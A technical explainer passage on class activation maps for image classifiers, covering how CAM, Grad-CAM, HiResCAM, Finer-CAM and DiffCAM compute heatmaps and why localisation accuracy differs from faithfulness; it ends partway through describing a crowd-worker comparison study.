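# Class activation mapping: how CAM, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and related heatmaps are made, tested and misread

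## What a class activation map is

Class activation mapping (CAM) draws a heatmap over an image to mark the regions that support one particular output of a neural network. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for the class "dome" covers the round upper part, while the same network's map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. This example comes from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the technique. Many methods now build on it. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers that propose, refine or analyse such maps, excluding the many that only show one as an illustration.

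Some people use these maps to learn why a classifier gave its answer, for instance whether it recognised a horse by the animal itself or by a photographer's watermark in the corner. Others use them to locate the object without drawing boxes on thousands of training images. The same map can serve both purposes, so it is easy to forget that they need different tests.

### Why position survives inside the network

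A convolutional network is a stack of layers, most of which slide small filters across their input. At each position, the filter multiplies the patch beneath it by a set of learned numbers and adds up the products. Many networks then set negative totals to zero. Each filter therefore produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, with high values where the patch resembles the pattern the filter has learned to detect. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014) describes a layer's whole output as a block with a height, a width and a depth, where the depth is the number of channels. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the last such block has 2048 channels of 7 × 7 cells each.

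Since every filter works on a local patch, each cell depends on a limited area of the image, called its receptive field. Neighbouring cells have neighbouring receptive fields. In a deep network these fields become very large and overlap heavily, which matters when choosing a layer, but the cells still keep roughly the same layout as the image.

Older classifiers discarded the spatial arrangement of features after the last convolutional layer. They flattened the final feature maps into one long list and passed it through several fully connected layers, in which every output number depends on every input number. The last of these layers produces one logit per class (a class score before the network converts the scores into probabilities), and nothing in the layers just before it corresponds to a place in the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives this as the reason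 to work at the last convolutional layer, whose features are the most abstract that the network computes while still preserving position.

### From a score to a map

The original CAM depends on a network that ends in global average pooling, which Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) introduced in *Network In Network* to replace fully connected layers, because those layers overfit. They made the last convolutional layer produce one feature map per class and used the average of each map as the score of its class. The averaging has no parameters to train, so it cannot itself overfit. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the test error was 10.41% with global average pooling, 11.59% with a fully connected layer in its place, and 10.88% when that layer had dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. Lin and colleagues also remarked in passing that one could read each feature map as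 a map of confidence in its class.

Zhou and colleagues kept the averaging and put one linear layer after it. The last convolutional layer can then have any number of channels, and every class draws on all of them with its own weights. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a channel, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. The logit of class $c$ is

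$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The weight of a channel is the same at every position, and both operations are sums, so their order does not matter:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The expression in the second pair of brackets has one value for each cell. That grid of values is the class activation map, and the logit is its average.

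Suppose a network has two channels, [[4, 0], [0, 0]] with weight 1 and [[0, 0], [0, 2]] with weight −1. To compute the score, the network averages each channel and then applies the weights. The channel means are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. To make the map, the weighted channels are added cell by cell, which gives [[4, 0], [0, −2]]. The mean of the map is 2/4 = 0.5, the same as the score. The top-left cell added 1 to the score, the bottom-right cell subtracted 0.5, and the other two contributed nothing.

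Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a plain sum, without dividing by $Z$. This would make the score in the example 2, but the pattern in the map would be the same. They also set the bias of the linear layer to zero because they found that it had little effect on classification. In a network with a bias, the bias adds a constant to the score that belongs to no location. The identity holds only for the logit. The probability of "dome" also depends on the logits of all the other classes, so the map for "dome" shows what raised and lowered the dome score but doesn't explain why the network scored "dome" above "palace".

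One can also build the map into the network. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) apply the linear layer to every cell before averaging. The predictions stay the same, and the ordinary forward pass (one run of the model on an image) of a ResNet-50 also produces the maps for all 1000 classes, as a block of 1000 × 7 × 7 numbers. This is very close to the one-map-per-class design of Lin and colleagues.

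The calculation so far is exact, but displaying the result involves approximations. Stretching a 7 × 7 grid over a full-size photograph assumes that each cell's value describes the pixels beneath it, which Mucsányi and colleagues call "a huge leap of trust". The values also need rescaling to a range from 0 to 1, and the choice of rule changes the picture. Setting negatives to zero and dividing by the maximum turns the example into [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. Mapping the minimum to 0 and the maximum to 1 turns it into roughly [[1, 0.33], [0.33, 0]], so two cells that contributed nothing appear at a third of full intensity. Under either rule, a weak map reaches the top of the colour scale just as a strong one does, so the colours alone don't show whether the score was high.

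### The general form

Most later methods keep the weighted sum and change what goes into it. Eshghi and colleagues give the common formula as

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right)$$

where $\alpha^c_k$ is the channel weight and ReLU, the rectifier, replaces negative values with zero. The rectifier keeps only the evidence in favour of the class. It also ends the bookkeeping: the example becomes [[4, 0], [0, 0]], whose mean is 1, while the score is still 0.5.

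These methods differ in how they obtain the channel weights, in the target layer (the layer whose feature maps they combine) and in the target score (the output they aim to explain). The original CAM uses the classifier's own weights, the last convolutional layer and a class logit. The target score can also be an answer to a question about the image, or the similarity between the image and a sentence. A few methods give each cell its own weight instead of using one weight per channel. A heatmap is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing the weighting method, target layer and target score, because changing any of them can move the hot region even when the image and model stay the same.

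The head is the part of the network between the target layer and the target score. In the original CAM, the head consists only of an average and a linear layer, and the derivation is exact only because of this.

### The localisation experiment of 2015

Zhou and colleagues tested how well their maps locate objects on ILSVRC, the ImageNet competition, which has 1.3 million training images in 1000 classes. They started from three well-known classifiers, AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, and removed the final layers of each, partly to leave a finer grid. They then added a convolutional layer with 1024 channels, global average pooling and a linear layer, and continued training on class labels alone, without bounding boxes. The modified networks have names ending in "-GAP".

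To get a box from a map, they kept the areas where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum, took the largest connected region and drew the box that encloses it. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if the class is right and the area shared by the predicted and human-drawn boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. "Top-5" means a network may offer five classes, each with its own box.

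| Network | Grid | Classification error, top-1 | Localisation error, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, unmodified | 7 × 7 | 31.9% | 49.34% |
| GoogLeNet-GAP | 14 × 14 | 35.0% | 43.00% |
| VGGnet-GAP | 14 × 14 | 33.4% | 45.14% |
| AlexNet-GAP | 13 × 13 | 51.1% | 52.16% |

The main competing method at the time coloured pixels by the gradient of the class score with respect to the image, and it reached 50.55% on GoogLeNet. A GoogLeNet trained with maximum pooling, where only the highest cell of each channel counts, reached 45.26%. Zhou and colleagues had expected maximum pooling to do worse than averaging, because an average rises with every part of the object that the network detects, while a maximum depends only on the strongest response. The gap of about two points between them fits that explanation, though it is not large.

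The best-known number from the paper is a top-5 error of 37.1% on the test set, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes. That result used a tight and a loose predicted box for each of the two most likely classes and a loose one for the third, a selection chosen because it improved results on the validation images. With the plain procedure, the error was 42.9%. A GoogLeNet trained with boxes got 26.7%, so for the same architecture, training without boxes gave an error more than ten points higher even after the tuning. I think "surprisingly good", which was roughly the paper's claim, is a fair description for a method that takes almost no computation to run.

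A second test used photographs of 200 bird species. The team fitted a linear classifier to the network's pooled features without retraining the network on birds. The resulting boxes met the same overlap criterion in 41.0% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to these boxes and classifying them again raised species accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%, while cropping to human-drawn boxes gave 70.5%.

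### Explaining a decision is a different task

All of these numbers measure localisation accuracy, which is how much a heatmap overlaps the object that people marked. Faithfulness is how well a heatmap reflects what the model used for its output. The experiment is evidence only of localisation accuracy, though people often take it as evidence of faithfulness too.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that recognises trains by the tracks or boats by the water. A correct explanation highlights the tracks or the water, so it overlaps poorly with the object, while a false explanation that highlights the boat scores well. Anyone who chooses a method by overlap will therefore choose the false one, and won't be warned that the classifier relies on the background. People can't draw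 a better answer key by hand either. Draelos and Carin point out that if people could identify the regions a network had used, they wouldn't need explanation methods.

Mucsányi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the 2015 experiment. They argue that the right explanation depends on the image, the class and the model, whereas a human-drawn box depends only on the image and the class. Replacing the model with one that works in a completely different way would not change the box, so matching the box does not by itself show that an explanation is faithful to the model.

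Overlap between a heatmap and the object is probably sometimes a tolerable proxy for faithfulness, but relying on it assumes that the classifier uses the object, which is what an explanation should check. That assumption is unsafe for some datasets. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports that earlier researchers could predict tumour type in a widely used collection of brain-tumour scans from information outside the tumour. A doctor hopes to see a heatmap that sits on the lesion, but such a map would be misleading if the classifier relied on those other cues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls agreement with human annotation "plausibility" and notes that a map can overlap perfectly and still be unfaithful. Some researchers nevertheless treat CAM as a segmentation problem and grade the maps by their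 overlap with object masks, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025).

A perfectly faithful map can also be a bad object finder, because a classifier needs only the features that distinguish one class from another. In examples from Zhou and colleagues, the map for "hen" covers the head and the map for "barbell" covers the plates. A box drawn around the hen's head would miss its body. Researchers who use these maps to outline whole objects therefore spread the heat beyond what the classifier used, deliberately making the maps less faithful.

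There is some direct evidence that a map can locate objects better while being less faithful to the network. Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on two networks whose heads were a single linear layer. For such networks, HiResCAM provably reproduces each location's contribution to the score, and Grad-CAM does not. On average the Grad-CAM maps overlapped the objects slightly better, at 29.4% against 28.9% on the first network and 31.8% against 29.1% on the second. The gaps are small and reverse for several classes, so they hardly show that unfaithful maps locate objects better in general, but they do show that a higher overlap score does not indicate a more faithful map. Similarly, the maps for the unmodified GoogLeNet and GoogLeNet-GAP are equally exact breakdowns of the class score, yet their localisation errors in the table above differ by more than six points. Zhou and colleagues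 attribute this difference to the coarseness of the 7 × 7 grid.

A map's overlap with the object is evidence about the model only when there is a separate reason, such as a proof, to trust the map. Draelos and Carin take the low overlap of their faithful maps as a sign that the networks relied partly on background and on accompanying objects. That may be right, but a map confined to an animal's head also has low overlap, so the overlap score alone can't show whether a network used the surroundings or only part of the object.

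### Which networks qualify

The derivation requires a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets are built that way, so the original CAM can be used without modifying them. AlexNet and VGGNet lack this structure, as do models that caption images or answer questions about them, which do much more processing after the convolutional layers.

In 2015, the only way to get a map from such a classifier was to rebuild and retrain it. Zhou and colleagues describe the resulting loss in classification performance as 1–2% in most cases, which matches their top-5 figures for VGGnet and GoogLeNet. Top-1 error rose more, from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, and the team had to add two more convolutional layers to bring AlexNet back to 44.9%. A more basic problem than lost accuracy is that the map describes the retrained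 network instead of the original one that needed explaining. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need to change the network with Grad-CAM, which takes the channel weights from gradients.

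## Computing a Grad-CAM heatmap and choosing the score to explain

Grad-CAM gets its channel weights from gradients computed in one backward pass through the model, so it works on any network whose target score is a differentiable function of some feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues measured a top-1 localisation error of 56.51% for Grad-CAM on a standard VGG-16, compared with 57.20% for CAM on the version that Zhou and colleagues had rebuilt for it. Grad-CAM's top-5 error was slightly higher (46.41% against 45.14%), but the classifier lost no accuracy.

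### The procedure

The method has nine steps, and most of them throw something away.

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the target layer, usually the last convolutional one. Fine detail that only earlier layers carried is lost.
2. Choose the target score $y$, for example the logit of "tiger cat". With a logit as the target, the other classes play no further part, even if one of them scored higher.
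3. Compute the gradient $\partial y / \partial A^k_{ij}$, the rate at which the score changes when one cell of one channel changes slightly. In code, this means setting the gradient at the output to 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, then working back to the target layer. The result is a linear approximation of the head around this one image, so it doesn't describe the effect of large changes.
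4. Average the gradients of each channel over all positions to get its channel weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

This discards information about where in the channel the score was sensitive, so heat can land on regions the model cannot use. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) found this fault in every CAM method it tested except HiResCAM.

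5. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the channels up. The sum no longer shows which channels produced the heat, so a warm beak could mean its shape, its colour or its texture.
6. Apply ReLU, which removes the evidence against the class.
7. Stretch the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation. This adds no information, and the smooth blobs hide how coarse the grid was.
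8. Normalise the map, typically by dividing it by its maximum. This removes any sense of how strong the evidence is.
9. Colour the map and lay it over the photograph. The blend mixes the map's values with the brightness of the picture, so it is worth saving the raw grid as well.

Normalising a heatmap discards its raw strength, which is useful information. In the pointing game, a common test, a map scores a hit if its hottest point falls on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for a classifier's five most likely classes and rejected a class if its map's raw maximum was below a threshold. Grad-CAM was right 70.58% of the time, compared with 60.30% for an earlier method called c-MWP. This test can't be run on normalised maps, because they all have a maximum of 1 and a threshold can't separate them. Anyone publishing a heatmap should print the raw maximum next to it, along with the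 class score and probability.

### Why Grad-CAM equals CAM on some networks

Take a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, and use its last convolutional layer as the target layer. The logit $S_c$ is then the sum of the channel averages, each multiplied by its classifier weight $w^c_k$, so every cell enters it once with the factor $w^c_k / Z$. The gradient is therefore the same at every position of a channel:

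$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

The average of $Z$ equal numbers is that number, so $\alpha_k = w^c_k / Z$. Putting this into the weighted sum gives

$$\sum_k \alpha_k A^k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w^c_k A^k$$

which is the CAM divided by $Z$. On such a network, the averaging in step 4 discards nothing.

In the two-channel example, $Z$ is 4 and the classifier weights are 1 and −1, so the channel weights are 1/4 and −1/4. The weighted sum is [[1, 0], [0, −0.5]], a quarter of the CAM [[4, 0], [0, −2]]. Its cells add up to the score of 0.5, which is also the mean of the CAM's cells. Normalisation removes the factor of 1/4. If the network pools by plain summation, as in Zhou and colleagues' notation, the weighted sum equals the CAM.

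The final heatmaps can still differ, because the original CAM has no ReLU and programs rescale maps differently. The proof also fails if the head has more layers. The gradient then depends on the image and can vary from cell to cell, so averaging it loses information.

### What ReLU hides

In the example, the bottom-right cell lowered the score by 0.5, but ReLU sets it to zero, the same value as the two cells that contributed nothing. If every cell is negative, the whole map becomes zero and can't be divided by its maximum.

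Selvaraju and colleagues justify using ReLU by its effect on localisation. Without it, their top-1 localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%, which they attribute to negative values marking other objects in the image. This is a good reason to use ReLU for finding objects but a weak one for explaining a score, because an object that counts against a class also affects the score. The same experiment shows that localisation error depends little on the sign of the evidence. Taking the absolute value of every gradient turns evidence against the class into evidence for it, yet the error fell from 59.65% to 58.19%. As they note, most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the benchmark hardly penalises a map for mixing classes up.

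Negating the gradients before averaging them shows the hidden part. The weights in the example become −1/4 and 1/4, and the map after ReLU is [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]]. Selvaraju and colleagues call such maps counterfactual explanations and interpret the warm regions as those whose removal would make the model more confident. Gradients measure the effect of small changes, and removing a region is a large change, so it is worth testing this interpretation by covering the region and running the model again. The negated map is the negative part of the sum from step 5, so it doesn't need a second backward pass. Plotting that sum with one colour for positive values and another for negative values keeps both on the same scale, unlike normalising two maps separately.

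### Guided Grad-CAM

A 14 × 14 map can locate a cat but is too coarse to show its stripes. Guided Grad-CAM adds this detail by enlarging the map and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a method that carries gradients back to the image and lets only positive ones through each ReLU. The product shows stripes and pointed ears inside the region that Grad-CAM selected, and Selvaraju and colleagues used it in their studies with human raters. It is easy to read too much into this detail, because Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog", and only the coarse map ties the image to the class. Tests that randomise a network's weights check whether such detail depends on what the model learned.

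### Logit or probability

Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the logit, but later descriptions vary. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, describe Grad-CAM's target as "typically the probability". Software that includes the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, in the model will use the probability unless someone removes it. This changes the question that the map answers. Since $p_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_d e^{S_d}$, the gradient of the probability is

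$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p_c (1 - p_c) \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_{d \neq c} q_d \frac{\partial S_d}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right), \qquad q_d = \frac{p_d}{1 - p_c}$$

where $q_d$ is class $d$'s share of the probability that $c$ leaves over.

The factor in front is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when it is 0.9999, so the gradient nearly vanishes for confident predictions. Every channel has the same factor, so normalisation would cancel it if the arithmetic had unlimited precision. In practice, the probability can round to exactly 1, which leaves a blank map or one made of rounding errors.

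The bracket makes a bigger difference in ordinary cases. It subtracts a weighted average of the rival classes' gradients, so a probability map always compares the chosen class with its rivals, and which rivals matter most depends on the image. With only two classes, the bracket is the gradient of $S_c - S_d$. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) makes the same comparison by subtracting the CAM of the wrong class from the CAM of the right one before normalising, because the difference between the logits decides the label.

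One good reason to compare logits is that adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit is partly arbitrary. Suppose that in the two-channel example every class's weight for the second channel goes up by 3. That channel has a mean of 0.5, so every logit rises by 1.5 and no prediction changes. But the weights for our class are now 1 and 2, and its CAM is [[4, 0], [0, 4]]. The bottom-right cell, which used to count against the class, now ties for the highest value. A map of the difference between two logits would have stayed the same. Someone could also manipulate heatmaps on purpose. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) trains networks to classify images while matching a prescribed heatmap, then compares their maps with those of untampered networks. This tests how far different CAM variants can be manipulated, including the paper's own variant, which is based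 on the full decision.

The logit remains the better target for finding everything that supports a class, including evidence it shares with competing classes. It also gives a map for classes to which the model assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about $10^{-20}$. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals. They present this as robustness, which is fair for locating the animals. But a convincing map for a class is not evidence that the model predicted that class, and neither of these maps explains why the model predicted "airliner".

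### Captions, answers and feature vectors

For a captioning model, Selvaraju and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability of the whole caption. In one photograph, the map covered a pizza and a man but not the woman nearby, whom the caption didn't mention. This log-probability is a sum over the words, so the map before ReLU is the sum of the maps for each word. To find what supports "pizza", one would use that word's score alone. *Diffusion-CAM* (2026) reports better results than Grad-CAM on all four of its metrics for captions from more recent multimodal language models.

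A question-answering model that picks from a fixed list gives each answer a score, and any of these scores can be the target. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the red lower part, the map for "yellow" the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" the whole hydrant. A user can also map answers the model did not give, with the same caution as for the airliner.

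Some models have no classes to choose from. Person re-identification systems look for photographs of the same person from different cameras, and the people they search for are not in the training data. The network produces a feature vector for each photograph, and the system usually compares vectors by cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions. *FAM* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows why the obvious scores to explain fail. A map for the most similar person in the training data covered only what the two people had in common, such as an umbrella, trousers and shoes. A map for the similarity to another photograph changed with the choice of photograph. A photograph's similarity to itself doesn't work either, because the cosine is at its maximum of 1 and its gradient is zero.

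FAM (Feature Activation Mapping) takes the length of the feature vector as the target instead. If the vector consists of the channel averages $F_k$, the channel weights are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \frac{F_k}{|F|}$$

so each channel counts in proportion to its own average activation, and the map shows where the strongest features are. That is a reasonable summary of the vector, although cosine similarity ignores length, so the target is a quantity that the matching itself doesn't use.

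Wu and colleagues tested the maps by keeping the warm regions of each photograph, blurring the rest and searching again. They measured the loss in retrieval precision as a share of the loss from blurring everything. On the Market1501 dataset, this share was 77.18% for Grad-CAM with a training class as the target, 79.05% for the gradient of the cosine similarity to the best match and 35.14% for FAM with gradients. A gradient-free version lowered it to 17.01%, but took 9.69 seconds per image instead of 0.05. But the size of the kept region varied with the map, so maps with larger warm areas had an advantage.

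### Finer-CAM: explaining the difference between two classes

Changing the target class may not change the map. *CASE* (2025) shows that Grad-CAM can produce nearly identical maps for an image's two most likely classes. This isn't always a fault. In *TextCAM* (2025), Zhao, Li and colleagues trained two linear heads on one frozen network, one to recognise shape and the other colour. In their examples, both Grad-CAM maps covered the same object. A ball's shape and colour are in the same place, so a heatmap can't distinguish between them.

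For two similar species, though, the user wants to know which part of the bird separates them. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, trace the problem to the classifier's weights, which are nearly the same for some pairs of classes. Blue grosbeaks and grandalas both have blue bodies and differ mainly in the colour of their wings. The body raises both logits, so it dominates the map for either. Finer-CAM keeps the rest of the Grad-CAM procedure but replaces the target with the logit difference $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar reference class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Gradients of a difference subtract, so the channel weights do too:

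$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma \, \alpha^d_k$$

Suppose channel 1 responds to a blue body and channel 2 to the wing, with the same activations as in the earlier example. The target class has weights 1 and 0.8, and the reference class 1 and 0.1. Leaving out the constant $1/Z$, the map changes with $\gamma$ as follows:

| $\gamma$ | Channel weights | Map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Grad-CAM) | 1 and 0.8 | [[4, 0], [0, 1.6]] |
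| 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.74 | [[1.6, 0], [0, 1.48]] |
| 1 | 0 and 0.7 | [[0, 0], [0, 1.4]] |

At Zhang and colleagues' default of 0.6, the shared body fades but doesn't disappear. The subtraction has to be done on the weights. Subtracting two finished heatmaps gives a different result, because ReLU has already removed the negative values from both and normalisation has put them on different scales. Zhang and colleagues found the resulting maps noisy.

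By default, Finer-CAM compares the target with the three most similar classes and averages the weights before ReLU. This is the same as comparing the target's logit with the average of the other three, so a single backward pass is enough. The method needs no images of the similar classes because it uses only their logits.

#### Results on birds and cars

The experiments used a linear classifier on top of the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Zhang and colleagues masked the hottest 5% of pixels and measured how much more the confidence in the target fell than the confidence in the most similar class:

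$$RD = (p^c - p^c_\star) - (p^d - p^d_\star)$$

The star marks confidence after masking (higher is better). They also ran the standard deletion test, which removes pixels from hottest to coldest and tracks only the target's confidence (lower is better), and measured how much of the heat fell inside the object's bounding box. In the table, the value to the left of each arrow is for plain Grad-CAM and the value to the right is for Finer-CAM.

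| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Relative drop | Deletion | Heat inside box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 95.3% | 0.174 → 0.192 | 0.079 → 0.076 | no boxes |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 58.4% | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.582 → 0.629 |
| Cars | 64.9% | 0.055 → 0.060 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.561 → 0.565 |

The relative drop improves by about a tenth on each dataset, and the gain appears in 29 of 30 comparisons across five datasets, two image encoders and three underlying CAM methods. But this measure rewards almost exactly what Finer-CAM optimises, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for comparisons with the second most likely class. The deletion test is more independent, and it shows practically no improvement. Even the small gain on Birds-525 is doubtful, since the supplement gives 0.080 instead of 0.076 for what seems to be the same configuration. Zhang and colleagues reply that the deletion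 test ignores similar classes and removes far more pixels than the fine details occupy. This is a fair criticism of the test, but the main claim still depends on a measure designed along with the method. The results support using Finer-CAM to show what separates two given classes, but hardly support it as a better explanation of a single class score.

#### Choosing the reference class

On Birds-525, comparing with the second most likely class gave a relative drop of 0.198, and comparing with the third gave 0.178. The fourth gave 0.174, the same as using no reference class, and its deletion score was slightly worse (0.081 against 0.079). The measure always uses the most similar class, so this doesn't prove that the map for the fourth class was wrong. It may correctly show what distinguishes the target from that class. For an Andean siskin, plain Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest,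 while comparisons with three other yellow birds moved the heat to the wing, the head and the back in turn. A caption that says only "Finer-CAM, Andean siskin" therefore omits the comparison class, which is part of the score being explained.

When the target looks very different from every other class, there is little to subtract, and Finer-CAM may fall back to an ordinary Grad-CAM map. A badly matched reference can also add heat. If a background feature has a weight of 0 for the target and −1 for the reference, its combined weight at $\gamma = 0.6$ is 0.6. The background then appears in the heatmap because it lowers the reference's score, even though it doesn't contribute to the target's score. The map correctly explains the difference between the two scores, but it misleads anyone who reads it as support for the target class. Comparing it with the plain Grad-CAM map will reveal the problem.

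Zhang and colleagues also trace many of their failures to misclassified images, where both methods highlighted large areas outside the object. Such images are common in two of the three datasets in the table, on which the classifier's accuracies are 58.4% and 64.9%. For these images it makes sense to reverse the comparison and use $S_d - S_c$, where $d$ is the wrongly predicted class, to find which parts of the image support that class.

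The idea also extends to models that find several objects at once. *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map* (Xia, Zhao and Chan, 2025) compares predictions within one scene to isolate the features specific to one detected object.

### DiffCAM: comparing an image with a set of images

DiffCAM replaces the reference class with reference images and doesn't use a target score at all. Let $z$ be the vector of channel averages for the image, $\hat\mu$ the mean of these vectors over the reference set and $S_v$ a matrix that describes how the reference vectors vary around their mean. The channel weights are

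$$w^* = S_v^{-1} (z - \hat\mu)$$

with a small constant added to the diagonal of $S_v$ so that the inverse is stable. A channel gets a large weight if the image differs from the references in a way that they rarely differ from each other.

Li and colleagues motivate this with a student who fails a language test. The model relies mostly on writing scores, but this student writes as well as those who passed and reads badly, so reading better explains the failure. The explanation depends on which images are used as references. Images from all other classes show what is distinctive about the image, those from one other class show why it doesn't belong there, and those from its own class show what is unusual about it. For handwritten zeros that a model had misread, mostly as sixes, references from their own class highlighted breaks in the loop and stray strokes. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues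 use the 100 most similar class averages as references.

In chest X-rays with pneumonia, DiffCAM's maps matched the doctors' boxes better than Grad-CAM's, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.492 against 0.467. Both did poorly for collapsed lungs, at 0.093 and 0.076. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, DiffCAM's overlap with the object was 0.534, compared with 0.528 for Grad-CAM and 0.535 for LayerCAM, another gradient method. These results all measure localisation. In a test that removed the highlighted pixels, Li and colleagues claim only that DiffCAM is competitive.

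Because the formula needs no classifier, it also works on networks trained without labels, and replacing a classifier's final layer would not change the map. The map can highlight a difference that the classifier ignores, such as a marker that appears on one hospital's X-rays, so it is better evidence about the features and the data than about a particular decision.

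## How averaged gradients mislead, and other ways to use gradients

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all positions, so its map can't show that the head uses a channel in one corner of the image and ignores it everywhere else. Suppose the target layer has one channel with activations [[1, 0], [0, 3]], and the linear layer after it has a separate weight for each position, [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. The score is 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4, which comes entirely from the top-left cell, and changing the bottom-right activation would not affect it.

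The gradients of a linear layer are its weights, so Grad-CAM averages 4, 0, 0 and 0 to get a channel weight of 1. Its map is therefore [[1, 0], [0, 3]]. The hottest cell contributes nothing to the score, and after normalisation the cell that produced the whole score appears at a third of full intensity.

The average also includes gradients from places where the channel isn't active. Suppose the bottom-left weight is −5 instead of 0. The activation there is 0, so the score is still 4. But the average gradient falls to −1/4, which makes both active cells of the map negative. ReLU then sets them to 0, so the map is blank even though the class has a positive score.

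More generally, as Draelos and Carin point out, each channel's part of a Grad-CAM map has the same pattern as the channel's activations, with the signs either all kept or all flipped. It can't strengthen one cell and weaken another, even if the head treats them in opposite ways.

### HiResCAM and its guarantee

HiResCAM skips the averaging. It multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell, then adds up the channels:

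$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k \right)$$

where $\odot$ stands for the cell-by-cell product. In the example, this gives [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. Changing the bottom-left weight to −5 makes no difference, because HiResCAM multiplies that gradient by an activation of 0. The method needs the same single backward pass as Grad-CAM.

Draelos and Carin prove that the map is exact under two conditions: the target layer is the last convolutional layer, and a single fully connected layer follows it. The logit is then

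$$S_c = \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij} \right) + b_c$$

where $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ is the weight for class $c$ of channel $k$ at one position, and $b_c$ is the bias. The bracket is the HiResCAM map before ReLU. Each cell's value is what that cell added to the logit or took away from it, and the cells add up to the logit minus the bias.

With more layers in the head, cells can interact, and a cell's value in the heatmap no longer has this meaning. Suppose a head computes ReLU(a + b − 3) from two cells, a and b, that both equal 2. The score is 1 and both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM assigns 2 to each cell, although removing either one would lower the score by only 1. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method with a guarantee for every convolutional network. For sensitive applications, they recommend a network that meets the conditions of CAM or HiResCAM, which means choosing the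 explanation method before training the model.

A weaker property holds for any head. If a cell has no path to the score, its gradient is zero, so HiResCAM assigns it a value of zero. But the gradient can also be zero at a cell that mattered a great deal.

*On Thin Ice* (2025) uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM to explain how Faster R-CNN, an object detector, detects animals in aerial photographs. LayerCAM also multiplies cell by cell, but keeps only positive gradients. The stated reason for using these methods is that the animals are often small, faint or partly hidden, so spatial detail matters. That is a good reason to avoid averaging, but the detector has several more layers after the target layer, so HiResCAM's exactness proof doesn't cover these maps.

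### How the maps differ on photographs

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes. They trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on 7,087 images and tested them on 1,449. Both had one fully connected layer and no global average pooling, because with pooling the two methods would have produced the same maps.

They measured how far each Grad-CAM map was from the true contributions of the locations. The mean distance varied by class from about 0.6 for sofas to 3.0 for aeroplanes on the ResNet variant, and from 0.7 to 2.8 on the DenseNet variant. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, as the proof guarantees. The Grad-CAM distances are hard to interpret without a scale for what counts as a large error, but they show that averaging changes the maps on trained networks and real photographs, and does so much more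 for some classes than for others.

To find out what the difference looks like, Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps. The two maps in each pair explained the same class in the same photograph, and the workers didn't know which method had produced which map. Five workers answered three questions about each pair, which gave 3,750 answers from 42 people.

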